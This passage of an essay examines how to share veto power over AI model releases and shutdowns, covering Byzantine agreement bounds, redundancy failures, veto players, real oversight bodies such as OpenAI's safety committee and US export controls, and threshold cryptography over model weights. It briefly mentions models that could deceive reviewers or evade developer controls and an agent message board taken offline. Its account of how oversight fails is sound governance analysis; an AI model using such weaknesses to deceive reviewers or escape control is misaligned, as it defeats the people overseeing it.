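The 2*f* + 1 bound assumes that everyone sees the same votes. Agreement is harder when parties have to reach it by sending each other messages, because a dishonest party can tell different people different things. *The Byzantine Generals Problem* (Lamport, Shostak and Pease, 1982) describes this case as a group of generals, some of them traitors, who need to attack or retreat together.

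Three parties cannot guarantee agreement if one of them is dishonest. Suppose a regulator orders the operators of two data centres either to halt a model or to keep it running, and both must do the same thing. The first operator is told to halt, but the second reports being told to continue. The first cannot tell whether the second is lying or the regulator gave two different orders, so it has to halt in case the regulator is honest. By the same reasoning, a second operator who really was told to continue has to keep the model running. A dishonest regulator can therefore make the two operators act differently.

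With a third data centre, each operator can compare three reports of the order and follow the majority. In general, Lamport and colleagues proved that withstanding *f* dishonest parties takes

*n* ≥ 3*f* + 1

Signed messages remove this requirement, since two contradictory orders with the regulator's signature would expose the regulator. But this works only if messages arrive in time for people to compare them. *Consensus in the Presence of Partial Synchrony* shows that 3*f* + 1 parties are needed even with signatures if nobody knows in advance how long messages might take.

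If a decision needs only two of three votes, one dishonest member can cause two offices to act on opposite decisions. Suppose one honest member votes to release a model and the other votes against. The dishonest member sends a signed "yes" to one office and a signed "no" to another, and each office sees a majority and acts before the two can compare signatures. Requiring three votes from four members prevents this when only one is dishonest, because any two groups of three share at least two people, at least one of whom is honest and would not vote both ways. Decentralized Thoughts' *On the impossibility of Byzantine agreement for n equals 3f* (2019) gives the general rule of waiting for 2*f* + 1 of the 3*f* + 1 parties, where at most *f* are dishonest. The other *f* may never answer, and even if *f* of those who do are dishonest, the honest ones outnumber them.

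A release committee at one company can normally use the lower bound, because one official record can hold all the votes. Whoever keeps the record could become a single trusted party, so every member should be able to check the published count against their own signed vote. The higher bound matters more if several governments or companies run separate controls and might lose contact with one another.

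### How extra guards can reduce safety

After the attacks of September 11, 2001, experts urged the US Congress to put more guards at nuclear sites. The political scientist Scott Sagan warned in *The Problem of Redundancy Problem* (2004) that extra guards could make the sites less secure in three ways.

First, an added component can cause a failure that defeats all the others. Sagan's example, in extracts reprinted in Farnam Street's *An Introduction to the Mental Model of Redundancy (with examples)*, is a jet engine that catches fire and destroys the rest. He assumes that 40% of engine failures do this. If each engine also has a 10% chance of failing, a figure exaggerated to keep the arithmetic simple, a plane crashes 10% of the time with one engine, 8.2% with two and 11.5% with three. The third engine therefore makes the plane less safe. At a nuclear site, the equivalent is a guard who works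 for the terrorists, and at an AI company it could be a reviewer who steals the model's weights. Reviewers can often vote without having their own copy of the weights, so a company can add votes without adding as many potential thieves.

The second problem is shirking, where people do less because they expect others to catch what they miss. Norman (2004), in *With safety and security, more can be less*, suspects this contributed to the crash of NASA's Genesis spacecraft, which more than 100 people had reviewed. The crash was apparently caused by switches installed upside down. In the five-reviewer example, if shirking doubled each reviewer's chance of passing a dangerous release to 40%, a three-of-five vote would pass 32% of them, compared with 20% for one careful reviewer working alone.

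The third is overcompensation, or taking more risks because a backup exists. Sagan applies this to the space shuttle Challenger, which exploded in 1986 after cold weather made two rubber seals in a booster joint fail. Four senior managers at the company that made the booster had supported a delay, but changed their minds when an official reminded them of the second seal. They had not considered that the cold could affect both seals. An AI company might approve a more dangerous training run because five reviewers will examine the finished model, even though a model that could deceive one reviewer might deceive all five.

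How much these problems matter is uncertain. In *Thinking about How Many Guards Will Do the Job*, Bunn (2004) replied that Sagan's results depend on assumed numbers and that no public data show how strong the effects are. In Sagan's model of shirking, a lone guard is 75% effective, and each extra guard lowers everyone's effectiveness by 15 percentage points. The best force is then two guards, who together are about 84% effective, and a force of six is useless. Bunn instead assumed that each extra guard lowers everyone's effectiveness by 15% of its current level. The best force then has five guards and is about 92% effective. If the reduction is only 5%, a larger force is close to fully effective.

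Bunn also argued that more guards can make an insider less dangerous, because a site with enough staff can require two people to be present for any critical task. In *How a System Backfires*, Ghaffarzadegan (2008) simulated Sagan's three effects and found support for the first two, but the third, overcompensation, did not make security worse by itself. The simulation was built on Sagan's hypotheses, so it cannot show how strong the effects are in practice. Bunn suggested measuring them in mock attacks, which would be more useful. An AI overseer could similarly give the same planted flaws to panels of three, five and nine reviewers and compare how many each panel finds.

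### Veto players and deadlock

Sah and Stiglitz assume that reviewers want the same thing and differ only in judgment. The bodies that oversee AI may also want different things. Tsebelis (1995) defines a "veto player" as any person or group whose agreement is needed to change the status quo. Change becomes harder as the number of veto players rises, as their aims move further apart and, for groups, as their members become more united.

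Suppose three bodies must all agree to change a rule that requires six weeks of testing before a release. Their ideals are 8, 9 and 12 weeks, and each will accept any change that brings the rule closer to its ideal. The first will accept anything between 6 and 10 weeks. The other two will accept everything in that range, so all three can agree on a longer test. Adding a fourth body that wants 10 weeks would not change the range. But if the fourth body wanted 5 weeks, it would reject every increase and the others would reject every reduction, so the rule would stay at 6.

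A veto player whose aims fall between those of the others adds little protection and little obstruction, while one with very different aims adds a lot of both. Adding the developer's investors and a consumer group to a release committee would probably protect against more kinds of abuse than adding two more engineers, but would also make the committee more likely to deadlock.

*Veto Players and Policy Trade-Offs* describes a perceived conflict between keeping good policies in place and adapting them when circumstances change. This conflict is acute for AI safety rules, because a rule that no company can easily weaken may also be hard to tighten when a new model has unexpected abilities. One remedy is to require more approvals to loosen a rule than to tighten it.

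Whether deadlock is dangerous depends on what happens by default. If a model stays locked up until everyone agrees to release it, deadlock causes delay and costs money but keeps the model contained. But when everyone must agree to switch off a running model, deadlock leaves it running.

### Starting, stopping and silence

The rule for stopping a model should therefore differ from the rule for starting it. If any one of five reviewers can order a stop, and each fails to recognise a dangerous model 20% of the time, at least one will stop it in 99.97% of cases. This rule has the same disadvantage as requiring unanimous approval, because a safe model can keep running only if all five reviewers leave it alone. If each reviewer needlessly orders a stop in 10% of reviews, a safe model reviewed once a week has an 88% chance of being stopped at least once in four weeks.

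A two-stage rule reduces this drawback. Any reviewer could order a stop lasting, say, three days, and three of the five would have to approve an extension. If the reviewers kept their original opinions, a safe model would still face a short stop in 41% of reviews but a long one in only 0.9%. A dangerous model would remain stopped 94% of the time, and probably more often if new evidence emerged during the three days. A dishonest reviewer could keep ordering short stops, so the rule might let each reviewer order one alone and require a second person's support for any more.

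Restarting a model after a stop should need as many approvals as starting it did. OpenAI resumed evaluations after taking its agents' message board offline. If several people had been required to approve the restart, they would have had another chance to ask what the board was for.

The rule also has to cover reviewers who don't respond. "The Byzantine Generals Problem" treats a missing order as an order to retreat. An AI release rule could similarly count a missing response as a refusal, but an absent reviewer could then obstruct a release as effectively as a hostile one. If approval must be unanimous and each of the five reviewers is unavailable 10% of the time, counting missing responses as refusals raises the share of safe releases blocked from 41% to 65%. Counting them as approvals would let about 0.17% of dangerous releases pass, roughly five times as many as when everyone votes.

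That increase is small if reviewers' failures to respond are random, but a developer could cause those failures by sending 2,000 pages of evidence the day before a deadline, or by scheduling the vote when the strictest reviewer is away. Sah and Stiglitz note that organisations that accept every project unless someone vetoes it need more communication, because a reviewer who rejects a project has to tell the others. If that message gets lost, the project goes ahead.

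A reviewer's silence should therefore count as refusal for a new release, with substitutes ready to vote when someone is absent. For a model already in use, permission could expire after a fixed period unless enough reviewers renewed it, so a deadlock would end with the model switched off. A sudden shutdown could harm hospitals or other customers that depend on the model, so expiry might at first block only new uses, giving existing customers time to switch.

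### The cost of waiting

Time limits prevent reviewers from blocking a release by never deciding. The time limit should start only when reviewers have all the evidence they were promised. Otherwise, a developer could use up the time by delivering evidence late. If the limit passes without enough votes, the case could go to the substitutes or to a higher body.

The order of review also affects the delay. Sah and Stiglitz note that a committee whose members all review a project at once is faster than a hierarchy, where each reviewer waits for the one before. If each of the five reviewers takes two weeks, simultaneous review takes two weeks and sequential review takes up to ten. Sequential review saves work because it ends at the first rejection, but with the error rates above, a safe release would still need about 4.1 reviews on average, compared with 5 in a simultaneous review. Saving less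 than one review does not justify up to eight weeks of extra delay. Reviewers who vote at the same time, without seeing each other's votes, also cannot copy whoever went first.

Sah and Stiglitz mention that delay can reduce a project's value because of what competitors do in the meantime, as in a race for a patent. With AI, delay could even make the public worse off, if customers moved to a less safe model from a careless rival. But every developer can make that argument about every other, so it cannot justify skipping review whenever a competitor is close.

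It is better to include the loss from delay when choosing the threshold. In the example where unanimity needed a harm ratio of about 460, if the loss from blocking a safe release were ten times greater, the harm from a dangerous one would also have to be ten times greater to justify unanimity. The developer should not be the only one to estimate the loss from delay, because it bears most of that loss while other people would bear much of the harm from a dangerous release.

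Staff may also evade a rule that delays them too often. Norman observes that dedicated workers will prop open a locked door if it gets in the way of their work. Employees who need five signatures for every experiment might similarly describe a risky training run as a routine test. Requiring five approvals is easier to enforce if it applies to only a few decisions a year, such as releasing a new model or giving agents access to the internet, and the rest need only one or two.

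## Bodies that can block a release

Several bodies inside AI companies and governments have, or once had, binding power to stop a release. How effective that power is depends on who appoints the members, what information they see, which actions they can stop, and who can overrule or replace them afterwards. In 2023, OpenAI's board fired the chief executive, Sam Altman, but he returned within days and most of the directors who had fired him were replaced.

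### A board that used its power and lost

In November 2023, OpenAI was a non-profit whose board controlled the company that sold its products. The directors chose their own successors, owed a duty to the non-profit's mission rather than to investors, and could dismiss the chief executive. On November 17, four of the six directors dismissed the chief executive, Sam Altman, saying that he had not been "consistently candid" with them. He was reinstated within five days.

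OpenAI's directors had the legal authority to dismiss Altman, but they needed other people to accept the decision. Microsoft, which had committed about $13 billion to OpenAI, offered to hire Altman and anyone who followed him. More than 700 of OpenAI's roughly 770 employees threatened to leave unless the board resigned. Many of them had expected to sell shares in a deal that valued the company at $86 billion. Three of the four directors who voted for the dismissal left the board as part of the settlement.

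A law firm that investigated for OpenAI concluded in 2024 that the board had removed Altman because it no longer trusted him, not because it was worried about the safety of the company's products. His removal therefore did not test a safety veto. The directors also explained themselves so little that staff had no reason to side with them. But a body that blocked a valuable model could meet the same resistance, because employees, investors and commercial partners would all lose money. A smaller power, such as holding one model back for three weeks, might be easier to keep because it would be a much smaller imposition on staff than a new chief executive.

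The board also saw little of what it was overseeing. Helen Toner, one of the four directors, later said they had learned of ChatGPT's launch from Twitter.

Microsoft and OpenAI also had a joint Deployment Safety Board to review new models for major risks before the public could use them. In late 2022, Microsoft tested a new version of its Bing search engine on users in India. Daniel Kokotajlo, a former OpenAI researcher, told *The New York Times* in 2024 that Microsoft had not obtained the board's approval, and that the board did nothing to stop a wider launch once it found out. A Microsoft spokesman at first denied that the tests had involved any OpenAI model, but the company later confirmed that some results had come from an early version of GPT-4 and that the board had not reviewed the tests beforehand.

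OpenAI's directors struggled to find out what the Deployment Safety Board had approved. Keach Hagey of *The Wall Street Journal* reported that Altman told them the safety board had approved three enhancements to GPT-4. Toner asked for the documents and found that only one had been approved. Another director heard about the test in India from an employee, just after a long board meeting at which Altman had not mentioned it. The safety board could refuse approval, but either company could run a model without asking for it.

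### OpenAI's safety committee

OpenAI's Safety and Security Committee has a firmer legal basis. OpenAI formed it in 2024 and soon relaunched it as an independent body under Zico Kolter, a computer scientist. The Decoder reported that the committee could delay a model's release until the company had dealt with safety concerns. In October 2025, OpenAI restructured its commercial arm as a public benefit corporation, a company that may pursue a stated mission as well as profit. The attorneys general of California and Delaware allowed the restructuring in return for 20 concessions, several of which concern the committee.

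Under these agreements, the committee, part of the non-profit parent's board, can require OpenAI to reduce a risk and, if necessary, halt a release. On safety and security matters, the commercial company's directors must consider only the mission, not shareholders' financial interests.

The committee has used its power. Not For Private Gain quotes Kolter's testimony from May 2026, in the trial of Elon Musk's lawsuit against Altman, that there were "two times where we sort of formally requested a delay of models". Kolter added that the committee had delayed other models by asking for more information before its final review, and that nobody had pushed back. This is the best evidence so far that a body within an AI company can hold up a release and survive, but it is thin. OpenAI has not said which models the committee delayed, what changed as a result, or how long the delays lasted, which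 matters because a company that accepts a delay of a week might still fight one of six months.

The committee's independence is also doubtful. In September 2026, all of the non-profit's ten directors but Kolter also sat on the board of the commercial company. Not For Private Gain counts six of the ten as having commercial ties to OpenAI or its market. For example, Bret Taylor, who chairs both boards, runs a company that builds chatbots with OpenAI's models. The agreements require that, by late October 2026, a second director sit only on the non-profit's board. OpenAI had not named one by September. The two directors it added in July joined both boards and run companies that are OpenAI customers.

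The committee's members are part-time, and Not For Private Gain found no public evidence that the non-profit employs anyone to help them oversee the company. The agreements require the company to supply the people and resources the non-profit reasonably needs. But at the trial, Taylor described the non-profit as a "grantmaking organization" and the commercial company as the part that "ensures safety". A committee without its own staff can ask for more data, but it has to rely on the company to find out what it should ask about.

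It is unclear whether the committee can stop internal deployment. Its remit covers the development and deployment of models, but the only order the agreements give as an example is a halt to releases. OpenAI has not published the contract that defines which decisions need the committee's approval.

However, OpenAI cannot quietly abolish the committee, because that would break its agreements with two states. Those states' attorneys general can also hire experts at the non-profit's expense. Neither the Deployment Safety Board nor the 2023 board had such outside support. Not For Private Gain wants OpenAI to confirm that the committee would keep its rights after the stock market listing the company is reportedly planning.

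### Anthropic's trustees and founders

Anthropic's Long-Term Benefit Trust influences releases mainly through its power to elect most of the company's board. It has a direct say only in release decisions that rest partly on marginal risk. For other releases, the trustees would have to persuade the directors they elected or wait to replace them. The Trust is not publicly known to have blocked a model.

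In *What AI Companies Can Learn from the Oversight Board* (Yoshino and Lemos, 2026), two members of the board that reviews Meta's decisions about online posts call the Trust "genuinely innovative" but criticise its secrecy. They note that its governing agreement is not public, that trustees serve for only one year at a time, and that shareholders can override it in ways few people understand. Short terms are a problem for any body with a veto, because a member who makes an unpopular decision soon needs someone's support to stay on.

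*Anthropic's dual-class share structure borrows ideas from Mark Zuckerberg, Elon Musk* (Fortune, 2026) describes further details that Anthropic disclosed when it filed to go public in October 2026. The trustees may not directly hold company stock. The seven co-founders hold a single share through a holding company, and it carries 50.1% of the vote on almost everything except the Trust's seats on the board. They keep that vote even if they give away most of their wealth, and lose it only if the number of co-founders in the holding company stays below three for 90 days. The Trust's power has no end date, but shareholders can amend it.

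This arrangement protects Anthropic from investors who want faster releases, because those investors could not outvote the founders, but it does less to protect the public from the founders. When Anthropic first described the Trust in 2023, it said that a large enough supermajority of shareholders could change it without the trustees' consent. If the founders' share counts in such a vote, nobody could weaken the Trust without them. At a hypothetical threshold of 75%, the founders could weaken it by winning about half of the remaining votes.

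The Trust could in theory elect directors who would dismiss a founder for insisting on a dangerous release. The founders could not immediately outvote those directors, but they could appeal to staff and customers, as Altman did. The Trust would be stronger if it could order a short delay to any release without having to change who runs the company.

### What Meta's Oversight Board has achieved

Meta's Oversight Board is the longest trial of a company giving an outside body binding power. Meta launched the board in 2019 to hear disputes about what the company removes from Facebook and Instagram. Yoshino and Lemos report that the board has issued more than 200 binding decisions on whether posts should stay up. It has also made more than 300 recommendations, which Meta may reject. By the board's own count, Meta has adopted about 75% of these in whole or in part.

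Suzanne Nossel, another member, applies this experience to AI in *Tying Tech to the Mast* (2026). The title alludes to Odysseus, who had his sailors tie him to the mast so that he could hear the Sirens without steering towards them, and ordered them to ignore him if he asked to be untied. In the same way, a company has to give up its power over the overseers before it wants to release something they oppose.

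Yoshino and Lemos propose several safeguards for a body that oversees an AI company. The company would pay the overseers from a fund it could not take back. Members would serve fixed terms that expire at different times, and the company could remove them only for misconduct or a similar cause. They would judge the company against standards it could not change for convenience, publish their reasons, and separate binding decisions from advice. OpenAI's committee did not publish its reasons for its two delays, though it probably could have done so without revealing anything dangerous.

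Meta's obedience is limited evidence that an AI company would obey a similar body, because restoring a post costs Meta almost nothing, whereas holding back a new model could cost billions. The board's decisions bind Meta on individual posts but not on its general policies. In January 2025, Meta ended its fact-checking programme in the United States and loosened its rules on hateful speech. The board later criticised Meta for making these changes hastily. A safety committee would have the same weakness if it could block a particular model but the company could rewrite the standard for the next one.

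*The Meta Oversight Board and the Empty Promise of Legitimacy* argues that the board has consistently avoided its hardest and most controversial questions. The best-known example may be its 2021 ruling on Donald Trump's suspension from Facebook. The board upheld the suspension but told the company to decide how long it should last. Its members did this on principle, because they thought the company should set a penalty under clear rules instead of passing the problem to them. Still, a veto offers little protection if its holders send the hardest cases back to the company.

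Another weakness is that the board's funding depends on decisions by Meta, the company it judges. GigaLaw's *Meta's Oversight Board Considering Changes Based on AI* relays a report that investment in the board was dwindling and that Meta had so far declined to let it work for other companies. The Oversight Board has also announced additional funding from Meta.

### What the European Commission can withdraw

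Since August 2, 2026, the European Commission has been able to enforce the EU's AI Act against providers of general-purpose models, the kind behind the main chatbots. It can demand documents, evaluate a model itself or through independent experts, and order the provider to restrict, withdraw or recall the model. Fines can reach 3% of worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher, according to The Next Web's *The EU can now inspect AI models, block market access, and fine providers 3%* (2026). Providers can challenge the Commission's decisions in the EU's courts.

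The Commission could therefore remove a model from the European market, but developers do not need its approval to release one there. It should at least know that a powerful model is coming, because developers must notify it within two weeks of a model passing a set amount of training computation, which can happen well before release.

Its power over internal deployment is much weaker. The act mostly covers models already on the market, and it exempts research and testing before release. By mid-October the Commission had reportedly asked OpenAI and Anthropic how they contain and test their models. Some lawyers argued that the exemption covers such tests, as The Next Web reported in *EU investigates OpenAI and Anthropic over agent hacks* (2026). On December 4, Reuters cited a Bloomberg report that the Commission planned to open formal investigations of both companies as soon as that month.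 The Commission's power to withdraw a model is still untested.

### How the US government stopped two models

Federal testing in the United States is voluntary. The Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), part of the Commerce Department, evaluates models before release under agreements with their developers. NIST's *CAISI Signs Agreements Regarding Frontier AI National Security Testing* announced agreements with Google DeepMind, Microsoft and xAI. OpenAI and Anthropic have had agreements since 2024 and have renegotiated them, according to Axios' *U.S. ramps up frontier AI testing as White House pivots toward safety* (2026).

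In May 2026 the White House came close to making review compulsory. The Next Web reports that a draft executive order proposed a mandatory 90-day review, but that President Trump rejected it over concerns that it "could dull America's edge on AI technology". The version Trump signed in June invites companies to give agencies access to their most capable models for up to 30 days before releasing them to trusted partners. The law firm Taft notes in *President Trump Signs Executive Order Seeking Government Review of AI Models* that the order expressly does not authorise compulsory licensing or preclearance.

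In August, the administration finished the details of a framework for testing whether AI models can carry out cyberattacks (Stanciuc, 2026, *US finalises voluntary tests for AI models' hacking powers*). The White House had still not published the framework in September, according to CBS News' *White House framework for testing AI models remains hidden*. Outsiders therefore cannot tell what counts as a bad result or what happens after one.

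The government had meanwhile found another way to stop a release, using export controls. On June 9, Anthropic released Fable 5, a public version of its Mythos model with added safeguards against hacking. On June 12, Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick ordered the company to obtain a licence before giving any foreign person access to either model. The order applied to foreigners anywhere, including those employed by Anthropic, according to Mayer Brown's *Commerce Department Extends Export Controls to Advanced AI Models* (2026). Anthropic complied within hours, and both models became unavailable.

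Accounts differ on how this came about. A person close to Anthropic said that the government had tested Fable 5 and approved its release, the Miami Herald reported. An administration official told Axios that another company had since bypassed Mythos's safeguards and that Anthropic had earlier refused a request to pause the release, according to RedState's *Trump Administration Slaps Export Controls on Anthropic's Two Newest AI Models* (2026). Both sources were anonymous and had an interest in defending their side. Both accounts could be true if one part of the government approved the model while another objected.

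Two weeks later, Lutnick allowed a list of approved organisations to use Mythos 5, citing "significant progress" in talks with Anthropic (Axios, *Commerce Department greenlights limited return of Anthropic's Mythos*, 2026). The same day, OpenAI released GPT-5.6 only to government-approved partners (Semafor, *US releases powerful Anthropic model Mythos to some US companies*). The Commerce Department later withdrew the controls on Anthropic's models completely (Fox Business, *Trump administration lifts Claude Mythos 5, Fable 5 export restrictions*).

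The federal government can thus stop a release very quickly, but its legal authority to do so is uncertain. According to S&P Global (2026), Jeffrey Kessler, the official in charge of export controls, told Congress that other agencies had not reviewed the order and that the law did not require them to. Bloomberg Government's *Lutnick's Anthropic Crackdown Claims New Power Over AI Models* (2026) called this use of export law unprecedented and questioned whether that law lets the government decide who may use a model.

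Export controls are also poorly suited to restricting internal deployment. The order barred Anthropic's foreign employees from accessing the models but did not apply to its American employees, so the company could still have used both models for its own research.

### States that require reports

California's SB 53 and New York's RAISE Act, which takes effect in January 2027, give nobody the power to block a release. Both laws require large developers to publish a safety framework and to report serious incidents within 15 days in California and 72 hours in New York. The maximum penalty for a first violation is $1 million in both states.

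The California and New York legislatures had both passed stronger bills. California's SB 1047 would have prohibited the release of a model that posed an unreasonable risk of critical harm, but Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed it in 2024. The first version of New York's RAISE Act contained a similar ban, but the legislature and Governor Kathy Hochul removed it in negotiations.

*Trust but Verify* (2026), published by the Carnegie Endowment, defends the more modest approach of requiring disclosure. It argues that AI changes so fast that governments risk locking in bad rules if they act early and serious harm if they wait, and that disclosure laws produce evidence for writing better rules later. The argument is reasonable as long as the laws collect the right evidence and someone eventually acts on it.

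SB 53 requires developers to assess catastrophic risks from their own internal use of a model and regularly send the state a summary. But the act counts losing control of a model as a critical safety incident only if it causes death or injury, and the attack on Hugging Face caused neither. The attack might have qualified under another category, which covers models that deceive their developer to evade its controls.

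The act also lets the state penalise a company for breaking its own framework, which gives companies a reason to promise less. Not For Private Gain notes that OpenAI wrote a new framework in May 2026 to comply with SB 53 and European rules. The new framework omits the older one's commitment to stop developing a model that reaches a critical level of ability, and it largely covers models that outsiders use.

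### How medicines came to need approval

Medicines have a full licensing system, under which nobody may sell a new drug until a regulator approves it. This system took decades to develop in the United States. A 1938 law required companies to send the Food and Drug Administration (FDA) evidence that a new drug was safe, but let them start selling it after 60 days unless the agency objected.

In September 1960, a company applied to the FDA to sell thalidomide, a sedative already popular in Europe. The agency's reviewer, Frances Kelsey, found the evidence inadequate and kept asking for more, and each request restarted the 60-day review period. By the end of 1961, doctors in Germany and Australia had linked the drug to severe birth defects. It harmed about 10,000 children worldwide. The FDA had still not approved it when the company withdrew its application in March 1962.

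However, the company had already given more than 1,000 American doctors about 2.5 million tablets to try on patients, because the FDA had little control over testing. At least 17 American children had birth defects as a result. In 1962, Congress required the FDA's explicit approval before any drug could be sold and gave the agency power over trials on people.

AI oversight still has both of the gaps that Congress closed in drug regulation. The Institute for Security and Technology's *Democratic Governance of Frontier AI* (2026) examines a proposal for compulsory evaluation by CAISI. Under the proposal, the agency could not block a release, and a developer could release its model if the evaluation was not finished in time. The institute concludes that the requirement would be only as strong as CAISI's capacity to keep up. Internal deployment is the equivalent of an unsupervised drug trial,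 because a company can use a model before any outsider has evaluated it.

A veto that covered only releases would hurt an AI developer less than it would hurt a drug company. An unapproved drug earns its maker nothing, but an unreleased model can still write software and speed up research for the company that built it. Such a veto might even encourage developers to keep their strongest models for themselves.

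| Body | Can it stop a release? | Has it done so? | Does it reach internal deployment? | Who can override or change it? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI's board, 2023 | Yes, by controlling the company | It dismissed the chief executive instead | Yes | In practice, staff and Microsoft |
| Deployment Safety Board | Only if the companies asked it | No known case | Not its role | Either company, by not asking |
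| Safety and Security Committee | Yes | Two formal delays | Unclear | The non-profit's board, within the limits of the agreements with two states |
| Long-Term Benefit Trust | Mostly through the directors it elects | No known case | Through the directors | Shareholders, by amending it |
| European Commission | Only by restricting or withdrawing a model from the EU market | No | Barely | EU courts; legislators |
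| US Commerce Department | Yes, through export controls | Yes, in June 2026 | Foreign staff only | The President; Congress; courts |
| CAISI | No | No | Only where companies agree | The Commerce Department |
| California and New York | No | No | In California, through reports | State legislatures |
| FDA (medicines) | Yes, before any sale | Routinely | Yes, through its power over trials | The health secretary; Congress; courts |

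### Whether the public should have a veto

A developer collects most of the profit from releasing a model, but other people bear much of the harm if it is unsafe. An article in Fortune (2026) points out that Boeing does not decide alone whether a plane with a structural problem may fly, and that drug companies do not make the final judgment on their own trials. Steele (2026), in an essay for the Roosevelt Institute, reaches a similar view from the history of finance. Steele accepts a narrow role for industry-run bodies, but not as a substitute for public oversight.

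The release of GPT-5.5 in April 2026 shows what a veto might add. Britain's AI Security Institute, a government body that tests models, needed six hours of expert work to find a way around OpenAI's safeguards against cyber misuse. OpenAI said it had fixed the problem, but the institute could not verify the final version, and the company released the model anyway. Transformer's *GPT-5.5 and the broken state of government evals* (2026) says the model may well have been safe, but objects that the public had only OpenAI's word for it. A public veto could have made the company wait for one more round of tests.

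Opponents reply that governments lack the expertise to use such a power well. The best engineers can earn far more at the companies, and politics can keep out those willing to serve. Transformer relays a report that the Commerce Department chose Collin Burns, a former OpenAI and Anthropic researcher, to direct CAISI, then changed its mind while he was joining. But only about five companies train the most capable American models, so a regulator would not need thousands of specialists. The Institute for Security and Technology suggests that at this scale, government-run assessment could be faster and more independent than assessment by a new private industry.

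Delay is a more serious drawback. The economist Sam Peltzman estimated in 1973 that the 1962 drug law had cut the number of new medicines by more than half, though other researchers attributed part of the fall to causes that also affected countries without such a law. With AI, a delay can also deprive people of protection. Axios reported that when Anthropic's models became unavailable in June, allied countries lost tools they had been using for cyber defence. A short hold that the regulator could extend only by giving specific reasons would limit this harm.

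The tolerable delay depends partly on foreign rivals. In April 2026 the Chinese developer DeepSeek estimated that its V4 model was three to six months behind the leading models. A 90-day review of every American model would use up at least half of that lead in released products, while a two-week hold would use up very little. Neither would necessarily slow research on the next model. The EU can impose its rules on foreign companies that want European customers, but it cannot stop them from selling elsewhere.

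The best reason for caution is that a government that can block a model without a published standard or a second opinion could use that power to punish a critic. Before the June order, Anthropic had refused to let the US military use its models for domestic surveillance and fully autonomous weapons, and the government had put the company on a national security blacklist. The order may have had nothing to do with that dispute, and its quick withdrawal suggests that officials had a narrower concern.

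Licensing makes political misuse of a veto easier to challenge but does not prevent it. In 2011 the US health secretary overruled the FDA's decision to let people of all ages buy an emergency contraceptive without a prescription. The agency's scientists had put their reasons on record, and in 2013 a federal judge used that record to find the secretary's decision politically motivated and reverse it. A veto over AI models would be safer if technical staff had to publish a finding before a political appointee could act, and if a developer could quickly appeal to a court.

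A veto also needs to cover more than releases. *It's Time to Regulate the AI Development Process* (MacCarthy and Beier, 2026) points out that the summer's cyberattacks happened during research and testing, before the public had access to the models. In such cases, a regulator would have to act before release, and could review a model before the company gave it internet access or set thousands of copies to work on research. *Policy proposal would require firms to disclose how they use AI* (DiMolfetta, 2026) describes a proposal by the advocacy group Americans for Responsible Innovation that would require companies to tell the government how they use AI to build new models. California already collects some information about internal use, but its officials can only fine a company that breaks the rules, not order it to switch a model off.

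## Shared keys over weights and shutdown

Microsoft could test its new Bing in India without the Deployment Safety Board's approval because nothing in the software required that approval. A stricter arrangement enforces the threshold rule in software or hardware, keeping the weights encrypted or the chips idle until enough people have used their keys. Anyone who wants to break the rule then has to bypass the technical control as well as ignore the policy.

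### Splitting a secret

The cryptographer Adi Shamir opened *How to Share a Secret* (1979) with a puzzle. Eleven scientists want to lock up their papers so that the cabinet opens only when at least six of them are present. With ordinary padlocks, the cabinet needs a separate lock for every possible group of five, which none of those five can open but each of the other six can. There are 462 such groups, so the cabinet needs 462 locks, and each scientist must carry 252 keys.

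Shamir replaced the padlocks with arithmetic. In the simplest case, the secret is a point on a straight line, and two other points are enough to draw the line. Suppose the secret is 7 and any two of three people should be able to recover it. Whoever sets up the scheme picks a random slope, here 5, and uses the line

f(x) = 7 + 5x (modulo 17)

where "modulo 17" means keeping only the remainder after dividing by 17. The first person receives f(1) = 12. The second receives f(2), which is 17 and so becomes 0, and the third receives f(3), which is 22 and becomes 5. The secret is f(0), which nobody receives.

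If the first and third people meet, they can see that the line goes from 12 to 5 in two steps. That is a change of −7, or 10 modulo 17, so the slope is 5. Going back one step from 12 gives 12 − 5 = 7. The other two pairs get the same answer.

Acting alone, the first person knows only that f(1) = 12. A secret of 3 would fit if the slope were 9, and a secret of 16 would fit if it were 13. Each of the 17 possible secrets fits exactly one slope, and the slope was random, so all 17 remain equally likely no matter how much computing power the person has.

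A higher threshold needs a curve with more random numbers in it, such as a parabola for three-of-five. Real schemes also use a number vastly larger than 17. Because the weights take up terabytes, a developer would encrypt them and split only the short key that decrypts them.

The holders can also replace their shares without changing the secret. If they add 3x to the line, the shares become 15, 6 and 14, but f(0) is still 7. A thief who stole one person's share before the change and another's afterwards would get the wrong secret. But two old shares still reveal the right one, so the holders have to destroy their old shares.

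### Approving without assembling the key

Shamir's basic method is weakest when the holders bring their shares to a machine to rebuild the key, because whoever controls that machine can keep a copy. Whoever set up the scheme also knew the key from the start.

Threshold signatures let the holders sign a message without rebuilding the key. A digital signature is a number computed from a message and a secret key, and anyone can check it with the matching public key. In the threshold version, each holder computes part of the signature from their own share, and a computer combines the parts.

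The same small numbers show how the holders can sign a message without assembling the key. Suppose that signing means multiplying the message by the key, modulo 17. For the first two holders, the key equals twice the first share minus the second, since 2 × 12 − 0 = 24, which becomes 7. To sign the message 4, the first holder sends 4 × 12 = 48, which becomes 14, and the second sends 4 × 0 = 0. Combining these the same way gives 2 × 14 − 0 = 28, which becomes 11. Signing with the whole key gives the same result, since 4 × 7 is also 28.

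This toy version is insecure because anyone could divide the signature by 4 and find the key. Real schemes use operations that are easy to perform but practically impossible to reverse. The holders can also create the key together, by each choosing a random line and adding the lines, so nobody ever knows the whole key.

A signature also approves only one message. The message could identify a model by its hash, name the data centre that may receive it and set an expiry date. A storage system that required such a signature would allow only that transfer, whereas someone with a copy of a rebuilt key could decrypt the weights anywhere.

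The holders still need to know what they are signing. In February 2025, thieves took about $1.5 billion in cryptocurrency from Bybit, an exchange that required several people to sign large transfers. The thieves had altered the software that displayed the transaction, so the transfer looked routine and the staff approved it with genuine signatures.

### Two people in a missile control centre

The best-known shared control is the American military's two-person rule for nuclear weapons. Its purpose is to ensure that "a lone individual cannot perform an incorrect act or unauthorized procedure", as quoted in The President and the Bomb's *Two-man rule*.

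When a launch order reaches an underground missile control centre, two officers check it against codes from a safe with two padlocks, one belonging to each officer. They then turn two keys placed too far apart for one person to turn both in time. Launching a Minuteman missile normally also takes a second crew at another site. Some weapons have a further lock, the permissive action link, which US Air Force doctrine describes as preventing anyone from arming or firing the weapon without an authorised code. A crew without the code cannot use such a weapon, even if all its members agree to.

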